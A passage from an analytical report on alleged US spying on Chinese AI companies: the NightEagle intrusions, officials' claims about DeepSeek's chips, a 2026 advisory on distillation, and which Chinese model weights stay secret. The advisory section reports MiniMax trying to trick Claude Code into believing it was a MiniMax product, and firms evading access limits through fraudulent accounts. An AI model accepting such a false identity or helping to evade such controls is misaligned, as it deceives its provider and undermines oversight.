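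Those confirmations concern a human spy and an old leak, so they don't corroborate an unnamed company's account of being hacked. Naming the victim makes an accusation somewhat more credible. The time centre has foreign partners, because its clocks contribute to the calculation of world time, and the public claim that hackers were in its network for more than a year could damage its reputation. When CNCERT describes only "a certain" research institute, no institution's reputation is at stake, and outsiders have nobody to ask.

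## NightEagle, a group said to have hacked Chinese AI companies

In July 2025 the Chinese security company QiAnXin reported that a hacking group it called NightEagle had been spying on Chinese technology companies, including some that work on AI, since 2023. This is the only publicly known case of alleged break-ins at Chinese developers of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. QiAnXin did not name the victims or formally attribute the attacks to a country, but it suggested the hackers were in North America, mainly because of the hours they worked.

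QiAnXin presented its findings at CYDES, a security conference in Malaysia, and on 4 July published a technical report, *Exclusive disclosure of the attack activities of the APT group "NightEagle"* (2025). APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", the security industry's term for skilled and patient hackers, usually working for a state. Cimpanu (2025), in *Chinese researchers claim to find new North American APT*, credits two of the company's teams, RedDrip and PanGu. PanGu appears to be the laboratory that linked the Bvp47 backdoor to the Equation Group in 2022.

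### What QiAnXin disclosed

The investigation began with a program on a customer's computer that started itself every four hours, according to The Hacker News. It was an altered copy of Chisel, a free tool that opens a tunnel from inside a network to a server outside. QiAnXin traced it to the customer's Microsoft Exchange email server. The hackers had obtained the server's machine key, a secret the server uses to check that data sent to it is genuine. The key let them run their own code on the server, and QiAnXin said this allowed them to read anyone's mailbox remotely. Cyber Security News reports that they stole email for nearly a year.

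The group also went after source-code repositories, where programmers keep their work, and backup storage systems, according to Cimpanu. But "went after" does not establish whether the group got in, and neither Cimpanu nor The Hacker News says how much code it took, if any.

The targets were in chips, quantum technology, AI and the defence industry. A passage from QiAnXin's report, quoted by CISO2CISO, lists "artificial intelligence, and large language models" among the targeted fields. QiAnXin found the first infection at a customer, so it should know what business that customer was in. But it did not say how many victims were AI companies, and there may have been only one or two. It also did not say whether they were leading developers or small firms building products on other companies' models.

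NightEagle used separate servers and domain names for each victim. Investigators often find new victims by looking for other computers that contact the same server, as Kaspersky did with the Equation Group, but this does not work when each victim has its own server. The hackers also pointed the domains at a working server only while they were active, about 1 per cent of the time.

OffSeq's *Exclusive disclosure of the attack activities of the APT group "NightEagle"*, an entry in a threat database, lists 21 addresses from the case. Several imitate products that an engineering company might use, such as Synology storage devices, the Java development kit OpenJDK, and FastAPI, a toolkit that programmers often use to put AI models online. Others imitate Chinese companies, including the email supplier Coremail. If the hackers chose the names to blend in with their victims' normal traffic, the list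 is slight evidence that they were interested in developers and their storage. But FastAPI has many uses besides AI, so the names do not confirm that any victim was an AI company.

### The working hours

QiAnXin reported that NightEagle operated only between 9 p.m. and 6 a.m. Beijing time, which is 5 a.m. to 2 p.m. in the UTC-8 time zone. It inferred that the hackers were in that zone, which the American West Coast uses in winter.

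| Time zone | Local time when it is 9 p.m. to 6 a.m. in Beijing |
|---|---|
| US Pacific, winter (UTC-8, the zone QiAnXin named) | 5 a.m. to 2 p.m. |
| US Pacific, summer (UTC-7) | 6 a.m. to 3 p.m. |
| US Eastern, winter (UTC-5) | 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. |
| US Eastern, summer (UTC-4) | 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. |
| São Paulo (UTC-3) | 10 a.m. to 7 p.m. |
| London, winter (UTC) | 1 p.m. to 10 p.m. |

QiAnXin's own choice of time zone fits badly, since few offices open at 5 a.m. The East Coast fits much better. China does not change its clocks, so a 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. workday in Washington runs from 9 p.m. to 5 a.m. Beijing time in summer and from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. in winter. Over a year, that schedule would cover exactly the nine hours that QiAnXin reported. The NSA's headquarters in Maryland is in the same time zone as Washington.

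This match is suggestive, but many Chinese technology companies have expected their staff to work from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., so hackers anywhere might choose the same nine hours because the offices are emptiest then. This explanation is less convincing for the attack on the university in Xi'an, where the attackers also took American weekends and holidays off. The accounts of NightEagle's schedule cover only the time of day.

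Outsiders could test the two explanations by checking whether NightEagle's working hours shifted when US clocks changed. An American office would start an hour later by Beijing time after the November change, and an hour earlier again after the March one. Hackers who were avoiding Chinese staff would have no reason to shift. NightEagle switched its domains on and off, and QiAnXin has published the domains. Some companies keep historical records of where domains point, which should show when the group was working, although they may miss a domain that was active only briefly. Cyber Security News calls the schedule fixed, which may mean that there was no shift or only that QiAnXin combined the data for the whole period.

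Even a perfect match would identify only the hackers' time zone, not their employer. Canada's signals intelligence agency, headquartered in Ottawa, is in the same time zone as Washington, as are many private companies and criminals.

Other security companies have treated working hours as a minor clue. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) describes Kaspersky's investigation of attacks on schools and universities in Africa and Latin America. The attackers mostly restarted their servers during business hours, but Kaspersky also found Chinese comments in their scripts and saw them use a Chinese online service. It concluded only that the operator spoke Chinese, and did not link the attacks to a known group. The American company Proofpoint went further and concluded that a group it calls TA419 is Chinese. According to NDTV Profit's *Chinese Hackers Posed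 As US AI Experts To Target Policy Researchers*, it based that conclusion on the combination of the group's malware, servers and choice of targets.

The malware and servers NightEagle used do little to identify the group. Anyone can download and alter Chisel, and servers set up for a single victim do not connect the group to earlier operations. QiAnXin therefore lacks the evidence that was most useful in the university and time-centre cases, a resemblance to leaked NSA tools.

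The targets are better evidence, because chips, quantum technology, AI and weapons are the subjects on which Washington most wants to know China's progress. A criminal who had read the email for a year would have tried to make money from the access. But Taiwan, Japan and South Korea would also like to know about Chinese chips and weapons. The hours of the attacks make those three less likely culprits, since their hackers would have had to work all night for two years.

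QiAnXin also pointed to the group's wealth. Daily Security Review's *NightEagle APT Group Exploits Microsoft Exchange Zero-Day* reports that the group rented servers and bought domain names in large numbers. But at $50 a month for a server and $20 a year for a domain, a hundred of each would cost about $62,000 a year, which many criminal groups could afford.

Together, the group's hours of activity and its targets make the United States a more likely culprit than any other single country. But the case is clearly weaker than the one against the NSA over the hacking of the university or the time centre.

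QiAnXin said it chose the name NightEagle because the group was fast and active at night. Cimpanu reads the name as a jab at the United States. That is surely right, since another Chinese company, Antiy, had already used "bald eagle" for American hackers. The name let QiAnXin accuse the United States without having to defend the accusation.

### Microsoft's reply and Kaspersky's finding

QiAnXin believed that the hackers had stolen the machine keys through a zero-day flaw in Exchange. That would be another reason to suspect a state, because such flaws are rare and valuable. Microsoft told The Hacker News that it had reviewed the report and had "not identified any new actionable vulnerabilities to date", and that its investigation was continuing.

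Microsoft's answer does not rule out a zero-day. According to Cimpanu, QiAnXin had not worked out the whole attack and did not know how the group first entered its victims' networks, so Microsoft may have had too little information to find one. The company would also prefer not to announce another flaw in Exchange, though it has a stronger interest in fixing one that hackers are using.

Kaspersky offered a simpler explanation two weeks after the disclosure. While responding to a break-in at a government organisation, it found unusually customised malware on an Exchange server. *GhostContainer backdoor*, published on Kaspersky's research site Securelist, says the malware is also known as NightEagle. The researchers thought the hackers had probably used a flaw that was already public, based on detection logs and clues in the malware. If that is right, the victim had failed to install an update,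 and a much wider range of hackers could have got in the same way. However, the two companies may have been looking at different victims, and a group with a zero-day would have good reason to save it for servers without known flaws.

Kaspersky's work is the best independent confirmation of QiAnXin's report. It is hard to argue that QiAnXin invented the malware when a foreign company found it while investigating a separate break-in. In *GhostContainer discovered* (2025), Kaspersky wrote that the malware might be part of a campaign against important organisations in Asia, "including high-tech companies". That is compatible with attacks on AI developers but doesn't confirm any. Kaspersky's account is mainly about a government network, and its finding does not make the American origin more likely.

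### How reliable is QiAnXin?

QiAnXin is a private company that works closely with the Chinese state. One issue of its magazine reported that its chairman, Qi Xiangdong, had met the Communist Party secretaries of the Guangxi region and two of its cities (QiAnXin, 2025). The same issue celebrated an anti-fraud app made with police in Shanghai, the company's work protecting the Zhongguancun Forum in Beijing, and its inclusion on an industry ministry list. These dealings are normal for a large Chinese supplier, but a company with such customers would be unlikely to publish evidence pointing to a Chinese group.

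Some Chinese security companies may be close to the state. TechRadar's *Massive leak exposes Chinese cyber capabilities, including its targets* describes more than 12,000 files leaked from one of them, Knownsec. The files reportedly include hacking tools and a list of 80 foreign targets. China's foreign ministry said it was unaware of any breach at Knownsec. The files do not concern QiAnXin, but they are a reason to be careful about treating any Chinese security company as a neutral observer.

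QiAnXin also had a commercial reason to mention AI, because it sells protection to AI companies and reports of a foreign group hacking them are good advertising. The main feature in that issue of its magazine, published three months before the NightEagle report, covered the dangers of using large AI models and how to guard against them, with QiAnXin's own methods as the example. The claim that NightEagle hacked AI companies may still be true, but it is the detail that matters most here and nobody outside QiAnXin can check it.

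QiAnXin's technical findings about the malware and the mailboxes are credible, and they deserve more trust than its account of who the victims and the hackers were. The company regularly publishes research on ordinary criminal malware, which foreign specialists catalogue and use. Unlike the Wuhan police in the earthquake case, it also gave other researchers something to test, and Kaspersky's finding supports a good part of its technical work.

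### Follow-up by 360 and others

The most substantial follow-up came from 360, CVERC's partner in the university case. In its annual review of hacking groups, *2025年全球高级持续性威胁（APT）研究报告*, 360 refers to NightEagle as APT-C-78 and claims to have discovered it. 360 had released a tool for detecting the group on Exchange servers on 3 July, the day before QiAnXin published its report, so the two companies may well have coordinated.

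360 places the group in North America and ranks it eighth among those most active against China in 2025. It also describes a different attack from the one QiAnXin reported. The hackers entered an organisation with links to the defence industry through a flaw in a web service the organisation had written itself. They then used the update system of a Chinese security product to install a backdoor on many employees' computers at once. This is useful additional evidence, although 360 publishes little that would let outsiders check it. The same method could work against an AI developer, since security software usually has access to every machine it protects.

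Two details in 360's account weaken the claim that American spies hacked AI companies. First, it lists the group's targets as defence, scientific research, information technology, energy and car making, and does not mention AI. An AI company could count as information technology, but 360 evidently did not think AI important enough to single out. Second, it lists APT-C-78 separately from the NSA, which it calls APT-C-40. 360 has blamed the NSA by name many times, so it would probably have done so here if it had found a match with the agency's tools. The separate listing may only mean that 360 could not tell which American organisation was responsible.

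Other sources have mostly repeated QiAnXin's claims, often without its caution, and the three described here add no evidence. Today's General Counsel's *NightEagle Exploits Microsoft Exchange Vulnerability to Target Chinese Tech and Defense* (2025), which summarizes a Dark Reading article, calls the case a notable documentation of Western spying on China. Malpedia identifies the group as "North-American, state-sponsored or affiliated", but it cites news items and briefings published after the disclosure and lists no malware for the group. OffSeq's automatically generated analysis instead attributes NightEagle to China.

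Chinese officials have been quieter about NightEagle than about the time centre. 360's review lists twelve reports from 2025 about North American hacking, several by state bodies, but the only entry about NightEagle is 360's own detection tool. The unnamed expert who repeated the claim about AI companies in August 2026 gave no new evidence. No victim has come forward publicly.

### Email and code, but no weights

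If QiAnXin is right, NightEagle completed the first two of the four steps towards stealing a model from some of its victims. A year of a company's email might contain passwords that give access to more of its systems, or at least show the hackers whom to trick into revealing one.

Source-code repositories and backup storage are closer to the third step. Training code is worth much less to a thief than weights, but a backup system might hold a less protected copy of the weights, depending on where the company stores them. However, QiAnXin did not connect either kind of system to an AI company, so the code could have belonged to a chip designer and the backups to an arms maker.

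QiAnXin did not mention model weights. It may not have looked for signs that they were stolen, or the victims may have asked it to keep quiet. The hackers may also have had little use for weights, because many Chinese developers were publishing theirs during those years while keeping their email and some of their code private.

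## What US officials have shown they know about DeepSeek and its rivals

American officials have made increasingly detailed claims about several Chinese AI companies, especially DeepSeek. Any detail that could only have come from inside a company would be indirect evidence of US access to it.

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in steps before answering and that rivalled the best American models. Few people in Washington seem to have expected it.

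### The surprise of January 2025

Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said DeepSeek "caught off guard" the intelligence agencies, according to Mint's *How spy agencies are experimenting with the newest AI models* (2025). His committee oversees the agencies and hears classified briefings, so his remark is better evidence of what they knew than the stock market's shock. Just over a week after R1's release, he was still asking whether DeepSeek was "really as powerful as it says", according to Bloomberg Government's *China’s DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (2025). DeepSeek had published R1's weights, so the US could answer that question without spying.

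Katrina Mulligan, who works on OpenAI's ties with the military and the intelligence agencies, recalled that her team briefed senior officials, some of them on the National Security Council, before the company released its first reasoning model. The team told them OpenAI was four to six months ahead of its competitors. DeepSeek appeared five months later, by the count of The Washington Times (2025). The timing matched the team's estimate, and Mulligan said the surprise was which laboratory caught up first.

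Analysts could have found signs of DeepSeek's progress in public sources. *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, says Chinese media had published glowing profiles of the company since 2023, including details such as the floor area of its new office. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, had written about DeepSeek several times. Some Pentagon employees reportedly used DeepSeek's chatbot as early as autumn 2024, and in December 2024 the company released V3, the model that preceded R1. The article infers that US intelligence agencies had not gone beyond initial research on DeepSeek, but acknowledges that secrecy makes this hard to know.

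Former officials and analysts blamed the agencies' priorities. In interviews with The Cipher Brief, Chip Usher of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, guessed that the agencies had not identified DeepSeek as close to a breakthrough, but stressed that he had not seen the current intelligence. He called for more work on foreign technology and industry. Jennifer Ewbank, a former deputy director of the CIA, said many national security officials still saw China as a "smash-and-grab" thief and overlooked its innovation. The opinion article adds that analysts must clear heavy bureaucratic hurdles before contacting American companies, because the agencies treat such contact as intelligence collection. OpenAI's forecast may therefore never have reached the people who followed China.

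None of these accounts claims that the NSA tried to get into DeepSeek and failed. But the surprise suggests that nobody in Washington was reading DeepSeek's email closely in late 2024, when its staff must have been discussing R1's test results. The NSA might have had such email without anyone noticing what mattered in it, since it once complained of having more data from Huawei than it could use.

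In December 2025 Warner said that the United States had seriously expanded spying into AI, chips and biotechnology only in the past two to three years. *‘Terrifying’* (2025), Newsio's repost of a CNBC report, paraphrases the remark, so "spying" may be the reporter's word. Still, it is the closest a senior overseer has come to acknowledging that American intelligence targets Chinese AI. By his account the expansion began around 2023, and it did not prevent the surprise over R1. The hackers QiAnXin calls NightEagle also began operating that year, which is consistent with Warner's account but doesn't show that they were part of the expansion.

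### A State Department official's claims of June 2025

Five months after R1's release, a senior State Department official gave Reuters the government's first detailed assessment of DeepSeek, in a report that NDTV ran as *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*. Speaking anonymously, the official said DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations and was passing user information to Beijing's surveillance apparatus. The official also said the company had large volumes of H100s, powerful Nvidia chips that Washington had barred from China since 2022, and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get around the ban.

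The evidence for military support included more than 150 mentions of DeepSeek in the procurement records of the People's Liberation Army and related bodies. Chinese military institutions publish many of their purchase notices, and Western researchers routinely search them, so someone could count the mentions without secret sources. Reuters could not verify the count. A mention might show only that an institute wanted to run DeepSeek's free model. The official said DeepSeek went further and provided technology services to army research institutions, but a contract for those services could appear in the same records.

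The claim about user data is harder to explain by outside observation. Direct proof would have to come from DeepSeek's servers, the agency receiving the data, or somebody at either end. But the official may have been reasoning from Chinese law, which requires companies to hand over data on request. Rick Ledgett, a former deputy director of the NSA, had cited that law and the company's vague privacy rules in his January interview with The Cipher Brief, when he said the Chinese government "absolutely" had access to what people typed into DeepSeek. The official's word "willingly" raises the same problem, because an agency would need an informant or the messages of DeepSeek's managers to know their attitude, unless the official only meant that nobody had seen them resist.

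Commercial records could easily account for the claims about chips. Asia Times reports that SemiAnalysis estimated in January that DeepSeek had access to about 10,000 H100s, and that a House committee accused it in April of obtaining Nvidia chips illicitly. In February, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained restricted Nvidia chips. According to court papers, two of them falsely told the American suppliers that the servers would not go to unauthorised recipients. Investigators in such cases collect customs declarations, invoices and bank transfers, which can expose a shell company without access to the buyer's network. The official also said that DeepSeek was seeking remote access to American chips in Southeast Asian data centres, which an operator could have reported after receiving an enquiry.

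Nvidia contradicted the official, saying its own review indicated that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, which Washington allowed it to sell to China until October 2023. Three other people told Reuters that DeepSeek did have H100s bought after the ban, though far fewer than the 50,000 that a rival's chief executive had suggested. The official would not say whether the attempts to evade the controls had succeeded. In August 2025, three Republican senators were still asking the Commerce Department for any findings on whether Chinese open models had depended on improperly obtained chips (Budd, Cassidy and Cornyn, 2025).

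### Blackwell chips in Inner Mongolia

The claim that most suggests a secret source came in February 2026, when a senior Trump administration official said DeepSeek had trained its next model, still unreleased, on Blackwell chips, then Nvidia's most advanced. The US bans their export to China. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) reports that the chips were probably in DeepSeek's data centre in Inner Mongolia, and that the US believed DeepSeek would remove technical signs of their use. The official would not say how the government knew or how DeepSeek had got the chips.

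Nobody outside DeepSeek could examine an unreleased model, so the official must have relied on suppliers, informants, intercepted messages or the press. The press may well have been the source, since The Information, a US technology news site, had already reported that DeepSeek was smuggling chips into China to train its next model. If reporters could learn that, people in the chip trade or at the company were talking, and a government could have heard it from them too.

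Satellite images may have helped US officials locate the data centre. They can show a building's size, cooling equipment and power supply, but not which chips are inside. Construction tenders, electricity contracts and job advertisements might connect the building with DeepSeek. The official said only that the chips were "likely" there, which sounds more like an inference from several clues than knowledge of an inventory. DeepSeek may also store its model weights at the data centre, but knowing the location does not give anyone access to the machines.

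The alleged plan to remove the traces comes closest to needing access inside the company, because it concerns something DeepSeek had not yet done. An engineer's message about the plan would be excellent evidence, but an analyst could also have guessed it. A company that had trained on banned chips would not want to advertise them, and hiding them would be fairly simple. DeepSeek's V3 report named the chips it used, so the company might omit this from the next report. It might also remove code written for Blackwells, or avoid publishing weights in a number format that suits those chips better than older ones.

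The official's prediction would be hard to disprove, because if the model showed no sign of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, DeepSeek might have hidden its use of them or never had them. Daily AI Bites (2026), a little-known website, reports that DeepSeek released V4 in late April and had optimised it for Huawei's chips. This does not contradict the official, since a developer can train a model on Nvidia chips and then adapt it to run on Huawei's.

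Reuters had expected the release "as soon as next week", which was about two months too early if the model was V4. If the date came from the official, the error is weak evidence that Washington was not following DeepSeek's internal plans closely, though release dates often slip.

The disclosure is a reason to doubt that the information came from a spy in DeepSeek or a tap on its network. Once the story ran, the company could look for employees who knew about both the chips and the plan to hide them. An agency with such a source would normally try hard to keep those details secret. But the administration was divided over selling chips to China, and an official who opposed the sales had a strong motive to talk. Two former White House officials told Reuters that the news showed the danger of exporting chips, or how badly Chinese companies needed them.

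The official's public account covered DeepSeek's chips, their location and the company's use of American models, all of which involve outside suppliers or services. It gave no test scores or assessment of the new model's capabilities, the information an intruder in DeepSeek's office network would find most easily. Washington may have had this information and kept quiet, since early warning is more useful when the other side is unaware of it. However, the published evidence shows only that US officials knew what DeepSeek bought and used.

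### The advisory of September 2026

The February official also said the new model had probably relied on distillation, echoing complaints from American companies. Just Security describes three disclosures from that month. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. Anthropic said DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Google described similar attempts against Gemini.

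Government statements closely followed those of US AI companies. In an April memo, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused mostly China-based actors of campaigns to steal AI secrets (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). A State Department cable then accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, the same three companies Anthropic had named (TechRadar, *‘Extraction and distillation’*). Anthropic accused Alibaba in June (Shepard, *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*, 2026). In September the NSA, the FBI and CISA named six companies, and Anthropic had already accused all but StepFun and Z.AI.

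The advisory is much more detailed than the earlier statements, but most of the detail is the kind that American companies hold. AI providers log which account sent which request to which model and when, and the warning signs that the agencies recommend watching for come from these logs. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) mentions accounts that run around the clock, new subscriptions that reach their limits immediately, and groups of accounts that behave alike. When a provider blocks one group and the same kind of request arrives through another, the provider can infer that software is switching between routes.

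Logs also hold the text of requests, which can show what a customer is working on. The NSA, CISA and FBI reported that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to develop its own software, and tried to trick the assistant into believing it was a MiniMax product. Claude Code sends the code it works on to Anthropic's servers, so Anthropic could have seen both things on its own network, without access to MiniMax's.

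Chinese developers who use American models may be giving American companies pieces of their private code and research. An engineer who asks Claude to find a mistake in a training program usually has to send part of the program. US law lets the NSA compel American communications providers to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad in some circumstances. No public evidence shows that the agency has used this power to read Chinese engineers' exchanges with an AI model, but doing so would be a much easier way to get their work than breaking into their offices. It would not yield model weights, because developers don't need to send those to a chatbot.

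A few entries in the advisory suggest sources other than the laboratories' logs. One of the 18 models that Moonshot allegedly used is GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI publishes. If Moonshot ran it on its own machines, OpenAI would have no record of it. The agencies could have learned of it from a cloud company that rents out the model, from something Moonshot published, or from inside Moonshot. The list also treats "Claude Sonnet 4.5 Thinking" as a separate model, although Anthropic offers thinking as a setting. Resellers often list it under its own name, so the label could have come from a reseller or from one of the "transfer stations", the proxy services through which Chinese companies reach American models. A proxy service has access to its customers' requests, so an agency that collected its traffic would learn a great deal about several developers at once.

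The agencies also described "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks", which the companies used to check whether a provider was secretly degrading its answers. A company would normally run such checks on its own computers after the answers arrived. An informant, stolen code or intercepted messages could have revealed them. Anthropic might also have inferred them from its logs, for example if the companies repeatedly sent questions whose answers they already knew. Of all the details in the advisory, this is the one that inside access would most help to uncover, but the agencies gave no specifics that would show how they learned of the checks.

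Logs do not record what a customer did with the answers. The agencies nevertheless stated which Chinese models the copied material had helped to train, and their dates for DeepSeek conflict with the release dates of some models it allegedly copied. They listed 12 American models that DeepSeek had distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, seven months after R1 came out, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out that September. DeepSeek kept updating V3 during 2025, which could explain some of the later entries, but not the dates the agencies gave.

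Someone working from DeepSeek's own training records would be unlikely to make this mistake. The agencies seem more likely to have gathered the models that suspected accounts had used over a long period and linked them to DeepSeek's two best-known products. The Moonshot list has a similar flaw, since it counts "Nano Banana" and "Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image" separately although both are names for one Google model. Careless editing could also explain these errors, so they don't rule out better evidence in classified files.

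The advisory's summary is cautious about Beijing's role, claiming only that the government was "likely" aware of the distillation. In American intelligence assessments, that word conventionally means a probability of about 55 to 80 per cent. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* describes the practice as one that Chinese leaders tacitly encourage but don't direct. As The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out, the agencies were far more specific about technique than about the state's role. Logs from American companies would produce this imbalance. An intercepted order from a ministry would have justified a stronger claim, though the agencies may hold one and be protecting it.

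### Denials and later evidence

| Claim | Reply | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025: DeepSeek helps China's military and shares user data | None from DeepSeek or Beijing's ministries | Open: no proof published |
| June 2025: DeepSeek has large volumes of banned H100 chips | Nvidia said DeepSeek used lawful H800s | Disputed: three other sources told Reuters of a smaller number |
| February 2026: DeepSeek trained its next model on Blackwells in Inner Mongolia | No comment from DeepSeek or Nvidia; the Chinese embassy criticised export controls | Open: V4's reported fit with Huawei chips doesn't settle it |
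| September 2026: six companies distilled American models | The Chinese embassy rejected the accusations; no immediate comment from the companies | Partly supported by American companies' own disclosures; dates for R1 contradictory |
| September 2026: Beijing was likely aware | Rejected by the embassy with the rest | Open |

Chinese replies seldom addressed the facts. In February the embassy in Washington objected to "drawing ideological lines" and did not say whether DeepSeek had the chips. In September its spokesman, Liu Chang, called the advisory a "deliberate attack" on China's progress in AI, according to Shepard. The NSA answers Chinese hacking accusations in much the same way. DeepSeek's silence is slightly more informative, because a company accused of using smuggled chips could help itself by publishing purchase records. But DeepSeek may have concluded that Washington would not believe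 them.

The distillation claims have less independent support than they appear to. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete with the accused companies and benefit from restrictions on them, and the agencies probably drew on the same companies' records. At least one complaint predates the government's campaign. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports that OpenAI and Microsoft were banning suspected distillers' accounts soon after R1 became popular, and that OpenAI investigated DeepSeek at the time.

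Washington's timing raises the same doubts as Beijing's. The agencies issued the advisory weeks before Xi Jinping was due in Washington, while Congress was considering penalties for companies that copy American models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had threatened sanctions in July, days after Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model. Sanctions may reveal little more about what officials know, because the government can base them on classified material. A criminal case over smuggled chips would reveal more, since prosecutors would have to show a court how they traced the chips to DeepSeek.

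## Which Chinese weights are secret, and what they would be worth to the United States

Most of the leading Chinese AI models of late 2026 are free to download, so the NSA can get them without breaking into anything. Chinese developers still keep some things secret: models they have not released yet, a few that they sell access to but do not publish, versions without safety limits or adapted for military use, and the data and code behind them all. American companies have stronger models than nearly all of these, so stealing them would mainly show the United States what China can do, and would seldom give it a better model.

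### Published and withheld models

DeepSeek published the weights of V4.1-Flash when it released the model in September 2026, under a licence that allows commercial use, as Franzen (2026) reports in VentureBeat. Moonshot opened Kimi K3.1 Pro to developers on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

In August, Alibaba promised to publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max a week after launch (Zhang 2026, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*). But in November it launched the successor, Qwen4-Max, and kept the weights closed (Stan 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*).

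| Developer | Model | Weights | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4.1-Flash | Published | With the launch, 10 September |
| DeepSeek | V4.1-Flash-1017 | Published | Update of 17 October |
| DeepSeek | V4.1-Pro | Secret, if they exist | Announced in September as still to come |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8-Max | Published | Launched 3 August, weights promised for the following week |
| Alibaba | Qwen4-Max | Withheld | Preview on 11 November, launch on 16 November |
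| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Published | 12 days after launch |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | Published | August, after security reviews |
| Xiaomi | MiMo series | Published since 2025 | Delay unknown |
| ByteDance | Main Doubao models | Withheld as of 2025 | Not applicable |

Developers announce when they launch a model but not when they finish training it, so estimates of how long its weights stay secret are mostly guesswork. The best clue is the American official's claim in February 2026 that DeepSeek had already trained its next model. If that was V4, which reportedly came out in late April, its weights existed for at least two months before anyone could download them. Kimi K3.1 Pro may have been secret for a similar time, since Kimi's launch post describes it as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the later stage of training that teaches a model to carry out tasks, and Moonshot had released K3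 only in July.

### Signs of closing

Qwen4-Max is the clearest case in 2026 of a leading Chinese developer withdrawing from open publication, though Alibaba also withheld its Max models in 2025. Alibaba has a commercial reason to withhold them, since anyone can run a published model without paying its developer. Moonshot addresses this problem with a licence that requires a company earning more than $20 million a year to sign an agreement before selling access to K3.1 Pro.

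Beijing has also begun to treat large models as something to control. On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed new export rules covering 23 AI technologies. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that companies would need a licence to export the core technology of the largest or best models, including weights, source code, training methods and key checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). A model would fall under the rules if it met any one of three tests:

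- training took at least 10^26 calculations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights;
- it ranks among the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage or safety.

By ChinaTalk's count, no Chinese model released by 20 October had reached the first threshold. The largest had used about a fifth of the computing power needed to reach it. Four models had passed the second threshold, including Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max.

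The licensing rules are still a draft, but companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since the day of the announcement, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the draft would not cover technology that is already public, and that exports involving open-source AI could get automatic licences. In ChinaTalk's view, the exemption gives companies a reason to release their large models before the rules become final, so the rules could increase publication in the short term.

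Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's 2.8 trillion parameters less than three weeks after the announcement. The new rules did not stop it, which suggests they did not force Alibaba to withhold Qwen4-Max either. Thorbecke concludes in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is leaving the supply of open models alone for now but making clear that it could cut off that supply. Beijing also sent mixed signals earlier in the year. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*, Xi Jinping encouraged open source unconditionally, while the planning ministry insisted on tying it to compliance systems.

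Some developers are publishing weaker models than they could. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, report that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot reduced their latest models' ability to attack computer systems. They link this to Beijing's proposed ban on exporting AI tools for such attacks. The timing supports that explanation better for Alibaba and Tencent, whose models came out in November, than for Moonshot, which was selling K3.1 Pro a week after the proposal and had probably chosen its training data before the proposal was made.

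### What is left to steal

DeepSeek's V4.1-Pro is probably the most attractive of the unreleased models. In its September launch post, DeepSeek (2026) described V4.1-Flash as the smallest model in a new family and said it would route requests for its older Pro model to Flash until V4.1-Pro launched, so DeepSeek had presumably at least begun work on the larger model. Moonshot's comparison table of early November still used the October update of Flash for DeepSeek, so V4.1-Pro had probably not come out by then.

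Alibaba keeps the weights of Qwen4-Max secret, but anyone can use the model by sending requests to the company's servers. An American tester could learn most of what it can do that way.

Moonshot tested a version of K3.1 Pro that nobody outside the company can use. According to Metro Libre, this unrestricted version solved 90.5 per cent of the problems on a hard internal test of cyber skills, against 81 per cent for the published model. IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* reproduces a score of 85.7 per cent on the same test for DeepSeek's October update, which anyone can download. On this measure, stealing Moonshot's secret version would give the United States a gain of less than five percentage points over DeepSeek's public model. The test is Moonshot's own, so other tests might show a larger difference.

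Little is public about military versions. DeepSeek appears often in the Chinese army's purchasing records, and an army institute could download a model and continue training it on its own documents. The resulting model would sit on a military network, so breaking into DeepSeek would not give access to it. Beijing seems to expect such models, because its draft rules would ban exports of models trained on "core data", its most sensitive category of information, and of high-performance agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) for defence systems. A military version would be the most conventional target on the list for an American intelligence agency.

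Companies that publish a model's weights usually still keep its training data, the software that prepares the data and the training code private, according to ChinaTalk. These would be more useful for building the next model than for using the current one. Training records could also settle two of Washington's accusations against DeepSeek by showing which American models' outputs it used and which chips it trained on.

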